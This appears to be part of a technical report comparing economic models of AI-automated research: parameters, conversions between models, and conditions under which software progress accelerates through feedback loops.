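A better algorithm reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. It also makes the best current model more capable, so an experiment has to be larger to be informative. These two effects cancel, so the number of experiments stays the same. In this model, the estimate of σ is near zero, so the condition returns to β < 0.

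The factor x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. A constant x does not affect the condition, but if AI researchers became steadily better at extrapolating, x would grow and the constraint would loosen.

The evidence behind the estimate for this second model is weak. Whitfill and Wu had only one report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did.

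The cancellation also depends on what a lab does with its efficiency gains. A lab could stop trying to build more capable models for a while and use less and less compute to train equally capable ones. Informative experiments would then need less compute too, so the lab could run more of them. The closed loop describes this case when A measures how efficiently AI researchers of fixed ability run.

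But it may not last long. Davidson and Houlden suspect that there is much less room to cut the cost of a given ability than to improve ability at a given cost. The counter-reply is therefore strongest against estimates of r that count better models as extra labor, as theirs does.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson built a larger model, the Full Takeoff Model, two years before his paper with Houlden. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three CES production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Their inputs include capital, labor and effective compute. A semi-endogenous law like Jones's then relates research input to improvements in software.

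The model's counterpart of λ is its "parallelization penalty". The name is misleading, because a lower number means a larger penalty. At 0.7, doubling the number of simultaneous researchers speeds up progress by 62 percent, and at 0.1, by only 7 percent. In Kannegieter's runs with the model's best-guess settings, a value of 0.7 led to full automation in 2040, and lowering it to 0.1 delayed that by five years.

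Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 also cuts λ/β to a seventh of its original value, unless the modeler lowers β too so that the model still matches past growth.

Davidson and Houlden chose 0.6 for λ in 2025 and said they knew of no good evidence about it. Their model is also much narrower than the 2023 version, which includes hardware research and economic growth, both of which add feedback loops.

### The AI Futures Project's models

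The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. The scenario's takeoff model had a parameter r, with the usual threshold of 1. According to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group estimated r crudely by guessing how long human researchers would need to get from an AI that codes better than people to one that matches the best human researcher.

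The model's speed is easier to compare with other models than its r is. The group measures progress by uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research, and reports b, the time each doubling of uplift takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. In the AI 2027 model, b was about 0.7.

To convert b, note that in the closed loop uplift is proportional to A^λ, so it doubles once for every 1/λ doublings of software. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Over one doubling of uplift, the growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 2^((λ−β)/λ), or 2^(1−1/r), and

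b = 2^(1/r − 1), or r = 1/(1 + log₂ b)

λ has dropped out. Someone who knows only how quickly successive doublings of software get shorter cannot calculate r without λ, but someone who knows the same thing about uplift can. Computing power for experiments makes no difference either, because λα replaces λ throughout. A b of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about 2.1, and Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 corresponds to a b of 0.89.

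A separate AI 2027 model, which forecast when AI would surpass human coders, mistakenly let a lasting doubling of research speed double the growth rate of software forever. This in effect set β = 0, as in Romer's equation. The AI Futures Project later realized the error. Correcting it, and assuming less help from early AI systems, made the forecast date about two years later.

The group's newer model, from December 2025, centers on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the lab can run experiments. That rate depends on coding labor and computing power, with a σ slightly below 1, so adding coding labor eventually stops helping if the hardware is fixed.

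Under Whitfill and Wu's condition, this would rule out an explosion for any positive β. But taste is outside the CES function. A lab that chooses its experiments twice as well gets twice as much from each one, even if it cannot run any more of them. If taste grows as A^τ while the rate of experiments stays constant, then

dA/dt = k·A^(1+τ−β)

and growth accelerates if τ > β. The AI Futures Project calls this case a "taste-only singularity". τ takes the place of λα, and the ratio to compare with other models is τ/β.

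The value of τ depends on how quickly AI research taste improves relative to its spread among human researchers, and on how much better taste raises the value of an experiment. Under the model's initial assumptions, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median researcher. Each standard deviation then multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. If AI taste rises by one standard deviation per doubling of software, τ is about 0.6.

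With median parameters, the AI Futures Project finds that each doubling of uplift would take 20 percent longer than the last if taste alone improved. So τ/β is 0.79 and b is 1.2, which means that progress slows down. Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2, by contrast, means that progress speeds up.

The two models' distributions overlap more than their medians suggest. Successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of the AI Futures Project's simulations, while about 58 percent of the probability in Davidson and Houlden's range for r lies above 1. The shares with b at 0.7 or less are 17 percent for the AI Futures Project and about 25 percent for Davidson and Houlden.

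The groups disagree partly about which units to use. The AI Futures Project considers the number of parallel workers a much less natural measure than the quality of research taste. The difficulty with using taste is having to assume that standard deviations beyond the best human are worth as much as those within the human range, at least until taste approaches an upper limit.

In a 2026 update, one of the modelers raised the rate at which AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 and the advantage of top researchers from 3.7 to 4. Together these changes raise τ by 16 percent. With the same β, τ/β would rise from 0.79 to 0.92, and each doubling of uplift would take 6 percent longer than the last. A second modeler sets these two parameters to 3 and 4, which with the same β would put τ/β at 1.2. Small differences of opinion about taste can therefore move the model across the threshold. The update also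 added the time needed to retrain models, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### METR's simplified version

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces it to eight and drops research taste as a separate skill. Software follows

dA/dt = (H/(1−f))^a · K^ζ · A^(1−β)

where H is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and K is computing power. METR writes the first exponent as α, but it already includes duplication. It therefore corresponds to Davidson and Houlden's p = λα, not to their α, and is written a here to keep the two apart. Likewise, ζ corresponds to λ(1−α). Adding the two exponents gives λ, and dividing a by the total gives α.

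METR puts the total, λ, between 0.8 and 1, labor's share of it between 0.12 and 0.35, and β between 0.3 and 1. At the midpoints, λ is 0.9, a (λ times labor's share) is 0.21, and β is 0.65. If AI did all the research on fixed hardware, r would be about 0.33 at these midpoints, and only 1.17 even with the most favorable combination of values.

Feedback is even weaker in the model itself, because AI never automates every task and people remain the bottleneck on the rest. As automation advances, 1/(1−f) eventually grows as A^v, where METR's range for v is 0.24 to 0.67. Growth on fixed hardware would accelerate only if a·v > β, which never happens because a·v is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3.

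Even so, software improves by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million by 2035 in most of METR's simulations. Computing power and staff keep growing in this model, so progress can be very fast even when the condition for acceleration on fixed hardware isn't met.

### Conversion table

The conditions below assume fixed hardware. The column that converts them uses λ, α and β with the same meanings as in the rest of the report, whatever letters the original model uses.

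| Model | Research input | Its symbols | Condition for acceleration | In λ, α and β | Central values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues; Epoch AI | Research effort | r = λ/β | r > 1 | λ > β | r = 0.83 for chess |
| Ord | AI labor | r = 1 + λ − β | r > 1 | λ > β | None given |
| Davidson's 2023 model | Labor, capital and effective compute | Parallelization penalty = λ | Penalty > β, if research input grows in proportion to software | λ > β | λ = 0.7 |
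| Davidson and Houlden | Labor and computing power, σ = 1 | p = λα, r = λα/β | r > 1 at the current software level | λα > β | p = 0.3, β = 0.25, r = 1.2 (exponent 1.05) |
| Whitfill and Wu, σ < 1 | Labor and computing power | φ = 1 − β | φ > 1 | β < 0 | σ near 0, counting large experiments |
| Whitfill and Wu, σ = 1 | Labor and computing power | γ = 1 − α | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | λα > β | None given |
| Whitfill and Wu, σ > 1 | Labor and computing power | φ = 1 − β | φ + λ > 1 | λ > β | σ = 2.58, counting all research computing |
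| AI 2027 takeoff model | Research sped up by AI | b = 2^(1/r − 1) | b < 1 | λ > β | b = 0.7, so r ≈ 2.1 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Research taste times experiments | τ in place of λα | τ > β, or b < 1 | λα > β | b = 1.2, so r ≈ 0.79 |
| METR | Human labor on tasks not yet automated, and computing power | a = λα, ζ = λ(1−α) | a·v > β | λα·v > β | Midpoints: a = 0.21, v = 0.35, β = 0.65 |

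## Deriving the threshold with partial automation or several feedback loops

Unlike the closed loop, METR's model assumes neither full automation nor fixed hardware. The ratio λ/β still matters without these assumptions, but there may be several such ratios. If technologies improve one another, their ratios add up, and the sum must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate itself. If research needs several things at once, each ratio must exceed 1.

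### Multiplying along a route and adding the routes

Cunningham and colleagues draw their models as diagrams in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first is an input to the second, and each arrow has an elasticity. Better software can affect the speed of progress, dA/dt, by several routes through the diagram, and the effect along each route is the product of its elasticities. For example, if 1 percent better software makes AI 2 percent more capable, and each percent of capability raises research effort by 0.25 percent, then effort rises by 0.5 percent. The total effect is the sum over all routes. If the total is above 1, dA/dt rises by a larger percentage than A does, so the growth rate goes up.

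The simplest model with AI in it has two routes. Existing software affects progress directly, with elasticity 1 − β, and also indirectly, because it makes AI more capable and so adds to research effort. Let ε_C be the percentage rise in capability from 1 percent better software, and ε_E the percentage rise in research effort from 1 percent more capability. Growth accelerates if

(1 − β) + λ·ε_E·ε_C > 1

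Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β (assumed positive) gives

(λ/β)·ε_E·ε_C > 1

The product ε_E·ε_C is the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1 percent. This is the conversion exponent m, so the condition is m·λ/β > 1, the same condition that results from a change of units.

The same formula applies to partial automation, provided that m covers all research effort, including human effort. While people do most of the work, better AI adds little to the total, so m is small. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.6. Multiplying it by the example's m of 0.5 gives 0.8, so growth slows. If AI took over more of the work, so that each percent of capability added 0.4 percent to effort, m would be 0.8, the product would be 1.28, and growth would speed up.

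The rule also covers the earlier case in which better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. In that case, the condition is λ(α + (1−α)q) > β, and software progress feeds back through both AI labor and the number of experiments.

Passing the threshold today does not guarantee that growth will keep accelerating, because elasticities can change. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a training run needs two algorithms, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that algorithm a million times more efficient, the whole run still needs just over half as much compute as before. Gains are also limited when little room for improvement remains. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50 percent of the possible efficiency, its efficiency can only double.

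The loop also depends only on the abilities that help with AI research. Software efficiency could therefore accelerate while AI's broader usefulness does not, for instance because other kinds of work depend on data that remain scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

### How much one more point of capability has to add

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They define C as the exponential of this score, so a one-point rise in the score raises the natural log of C by one.

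They estimate that the training efficiency of language models and research effort have both tripled each year, so the return to research, λ/β, is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. For ε_C they use 6.5, the slope of the index against the natural logarithm of training computation. They assume that doubling efficiency raises the index as much as doubling computation does, by about 4.5 points. Growth accelerates if ε_E is above 1/6.5, or 0.154. In their example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching models made its research about 15 percent more productive.

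The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so m·λ/β in the condition is 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

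Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures a gain on engineering tasks, which does not speed up the experiments engineers wait for. Both reasons suggest the true gain per point is below 9 percent. But 9 percent is an average over 16 points, while acceleration depends on the gain from the latest point. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and Chan and colleagues expect newer systems are approaching the threshold.

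The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list two other estimates of efficiency growth that cover all of AI development rather than only initial training. One is 3.5-fold a year and the other, from 2026, is tenfold. If research effort tripled each year, the required gain would fall to 13 percent per point under the first estimate and 7 percent under the second, and the observed 9 percent would exceed only the second. But research effort may have grown faster, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

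In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are most uncertain about the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress, the effect that the comparison of 9 with 15 percent is meant to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating ε_E from spending, again taking an input's weight to be its share of the research budget. Let S be the share spent on running AI researchers, and γ the percentage rise in their output from 1 percent more capability on the same hardware. Then ε_E = γ·S. Older studies imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Multiplying that range by 6.5 raises it to between 0.975 and 1.95, which is close to Davidson and Houlden's estimates of how much more work a better-trained model does. With a return to research of 1 and γ at the top of this higher range, S would have to be at least 51 percent to reach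 the threshold. At the bottom of the range, even 100 percent would not quite be enough. Companies have published almost nothing about S.

### Two conditions when AI can do only some tasks

The 9 percent figure describes how AI capability has added to research effort so far, but does not explain what would keep it high. Tadepalli derives this from a model in which research is a large set of tasks that must all be done. AI can do some of them, and people have to do the rest.

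Let u be the share of tasks that only people can do, L the number of human researchers and X the amount of AI labor, measured in researchers. Hardware and L are fixed. As software improves, AI labor grows as A^η and the human-only share shrinks as A^(−μ). So 1 percent better software adds η percent to AI labor and removes μ percent of the human-only share. Tadepalli calls the first kind of improvement efficiency and the second capability. The tasks combine through the same kind of function as labor and computing power did earlier:

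E = (∫ x(i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here x(i) is the labor spent on task i, and σ measures how easily more output on one task can make up for less on another. Tadepalli assumes σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative.

The two conditions come from two limits on research effort, E. One is that E cannot exceed total available labor, L + X, which grows as A^η in the long run.

For the other limit, suppose AI labor were unlimited. Because ρ is negative, tasks with unlimited labor add nothing to the integral. The L people share the remaining tasks, which puts L/u on each, so

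E = [u·(L/u)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = L·u^(−1/(1−σ))

This is the most research that L people can support while they still do a share u of the tasks. Since u shrinks as A^(−μ), the limit rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)).

In the long run, research effort grows as fast as the lower of the two limits. The growth rate of software is θ·E^λ·A^(−β), so it keeps rising only if λ times both exponents is above β:

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

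Dividing by the right-hand sides gives two returns, λη/β for efficiency and λμ/((1−σ)β) for capability, and both must exceed 1. Since η is the conversion exponent m for AI labor, the efficiency condition matches the one under full automation. Partial automation therefore keeps that condition and adds the one on capability.

The table shows research effort for 100 human researchers and σ = 0.5.

| Tasks only people can do | AI labor worth 100 researchers | AI labor worth 10,000 researchers | Unlimited AI labor |
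|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 396 | 400 |
| 10% | 200 | 5,525 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 200 | 10,100 | 1,000,000 |

In the top row, a hundredfold increase in AI labor less than doubles research effort, because people still have to do the half of the tasks that AI cannot do. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that do not improve come to make up most of the total cost.

Research effort stays at 200 all the way down the first column, even as AI learns to do almost every task, because the total amount of labor has not changed and was already spread evenly over the tasks. A more capable AI can work on more tasks, but on fixed hardware it then has less time for each. Without gains in efficiency, the number of AI researchers is constant, and under Jones's law a constant number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth, let alone acceleration.

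Tadepalli's result also fits the rule of adding routes. One route from software to research effort runs through AI labor and the other through the human-only share. Once AI can do most tasks, the total elasticity is approximately a weighted average of η and μ/(1−σ). As software improves, the weights shift toward the slower of the two. Growth can therefore accelerate for a while because AI labor grows quickly, then slow when human tasks become the main constraint.

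### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 log points a year.

To convert the horizon into a share of tasks, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Tadepalli weights each task by the hours it takes, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task. Tadepalli also assumes that the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k), which is a Pareto distribution. Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining work. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from the measured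 lengths of METR's tasks, which gives a fraction of 60 percent.

The human-only share therefore shrinks at k times the growth rate of the horizon. Only part of that growth would continue on fixed hardware, because some of it came from larger training runs. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent to software. With σ = 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation, and staff growth of 0.86 log points a year, the return for capability is

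(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli reports 3.45, the small difference presumably being due to rounding. The efficiency return, by comparison, is only 1.07.

Although 3.45 is far above 1, the evidence for it is thin. METR's set has only 15 tasks with measured lengths above four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Extrapolated beyond that, the fitted distribution implies that tasks longer than 160 hours, or four working weeks, make up only about 0.6 percent of research work. This may be true if people can split long projects into short tasks and hand them over one at a time, but k is lower if many projects can't be split this way.

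Fitting the distribution to all tasks above one hour gives a k of 0.52, which would lower the return to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that no task can make up for another, would lower it to about 1.35. The capability condition still holds after either change alone, but both together would lower the return to 0.54, too low to satisfy the condition. Tadepalli notes that no direct estimate of this σ exists.

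To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Conditions that hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The baseline values satisfy both conditions, but only 49 percent of the draws do. The capability return is above 1 in 85 percent of draws, though in many of those the efficiency return is not. The efficiency return is the smaller of the two in 80 percent of draws. This result is more robust than the 49 percent figure because it does not depend on how close either return is to 1.

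Tadepalli's warning against reading such shares as probabilities applies to the 49 percent too. The ranges are meant to span the published evidence, and the data are too noisy to give a precise probability even if the model is right. The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. In the other direction, the model never lets u reach zero, but if AI took over every task, the capability condition would no longer apply.

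### Several technologies that improve one another

AI can also help design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises research productivity in the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

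Some routes from A back to dA/dt now pass through a second technology that takes time to accumulate, so adding up the routes is no longer enough. Cunningham and colleagues give the general condition, which they credit to Davidson and colleagues. It uses a matrix of elasticities, M, with a row and a column for each technology. Each entry is the percentage by which progress in the row's technology speeds up when the level of the column's technology rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of M is above 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular combination of its inputs, so the largest one measures how strongly the technologies amplify one another. With a single technology, M has one entry, and the condition is again that the sum over routes exceeds 1.

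A constructed example with two sectors shows how this works. Let A be software and B the performance of the chips that a fixed budget buys. AI research labor is proportional to A·B, and both sectors use it. In both sectors β is 1, while λ is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chips. The growth rates are

g_A = 0.33·(A·B)^0.7/A

g_B = 0.27·(A·B)^0.6/B

Software has an r of 0.7 when chips are held fixed, and chips have an r of 0.6 when software is held fixed, so growth in either one alone slows down.

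The matrix entries are the exponents in the expression for each technology's speed of progress, which is its growth rate multiplied by its own level.

| | Effect of software | Effect of chips |
|---|---|---|
| On the speed of software progress | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| On the speed of chip progress | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Applying this matrix to the pair (0.7, 0.6) gives (0.91, 0.78), which is 1.3 times the original pair. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 1.3, and growth accelerates.

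The same result follows from counting doublings. In steady growth, each doubling of research labor produces 0.7 doublings of software and 0.6 doublings of chip performance. Labor is the product of the two, so it doubles 1.3 more times. For two sectors that share their labor in this way, each with a positive β and an r below 1, the condition is

r_A + r_B > 1

The eigenvalue equals this sum here because β is 1 in both sectors. With other values of β the two numbers differ, but they cross 1 at the same point.

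| Year | Software growth, chips fixed | Chip growth, software fixed | Software growth, both improving | Chip growth, both improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 27% | 33% | 27% |
| 5 | 22% | 18% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 | 18% | 14% | 118% | 96% |
| 10 | 17% | 13% | 330% | 270% |

When both improve, the equations diverge after 11.1 years. The example is too fast in one respect, because it assumes that every data center gets better chips at once. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately.

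Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgment rather than calculation, that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI does the research: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Forethought argues that acceleration is more likely still with all three loops, as one would expect if their returns add up.

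### Loops through the economy

More capable AI also earns money, which buys more computing power and data. Cunningham and colleagues add terms for these loops to m·λ/β, and the total has to exceed 1 for progress to be self-accelerating. In one loop, which bypasses software research entirely, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs that produce still more capable AI.

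By their rough numbers, m·λ/β is 0.56, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.44. Suppose the loops work only through larger training runs, and investment in computing power rises in proportion to output. Since the elasticity of capability with respect to training computation is also 6.5, each point on the capability index would have to raise output by 0.44/6.5, or about 7 percent. That would be enormous for a whole economy, but Cunningham and colleagues note that "output" can also mean the revenue of one AI company, for which 7 percent is much easier to believe.

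*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of research by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold for a whole economy at 13 percent of tasks if AI automates the same share in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods, because hardware research has had unusually high returns.

The two-sector formula helps explain why the figure is so low. Davidson and colleagues assume that σ between tasks is 1. If AI does a share f of the research tasks, AI labor then enters research effort with exponent f, and the condition becomes f·(r_A + r_B) > 1. Bloom and colleagues' data give an r of about 5.1 for chips, and the computer vision estimate gives 1.4 for software. With these values, f only has to exceed about 15 percent, mostly because the return for chips is so high.

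It also depends on σ. If σ were 0.5, as in the table of research effort, automating 13 percent of tasks could never raise research effort by more than 32 percent, however much AI labor there was. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out such bottlenecks, which they consider important, but argue that growth can still be explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli's capability condition quantifies how quickly this must happen for software research alone.

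Davidson and colleagues say that output may take many decades to diverge when the feedback loops are only just strong enough to pass the threshold. In a simulation with much stronger loops, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, a singularity arrives within six years, but that simulation also leaves out bottlenecks. Explosive growth in this model does not imply that software could accelerate on fixed hardware, because better chips and growing investment may supply most of the feedback.

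### What each approach needs to have measured

All three approaches need an estimate of the return to research, but they differ in what else they need.

| Approach | Further measurements | Weakest point at present |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Gain in research effort from each increase in AI capability | Surveys report the gain from using AI at all, not from using a better model |
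| Tadepalli | Growth of the time horizon, distribution of research work over task lengths, and σ between tasks | Few long tasks, and no direct estimate of σ |
| Davidson and colleagues | Returns to research in each sector, labor's share of income, and share of tasks automated in each sector | The 13 percent threshold assumes that σ is 1 |

Cunningham and colleagues' approach does not require knowing how people and AI systems combine their work. A company could randomly assign teams its newest model or the previous one and compare how much research they complete. The result would apply only to that pair of models, so the company would have to repeat the experiment with each release. Tadepalli's approach can use existing records. It is also more informative about the future, but only if the distribution of task lengths and σ stay the same as AI moves on to longer tasks.

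Better data on which tasks AI can do would help with both partial automation and the economy-wide model. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It has published only the overall shares. If it released the individual ratings at several dates, researchers could measure how fast the human-only share is shrinking instead of inferring it from 15 long tasks.
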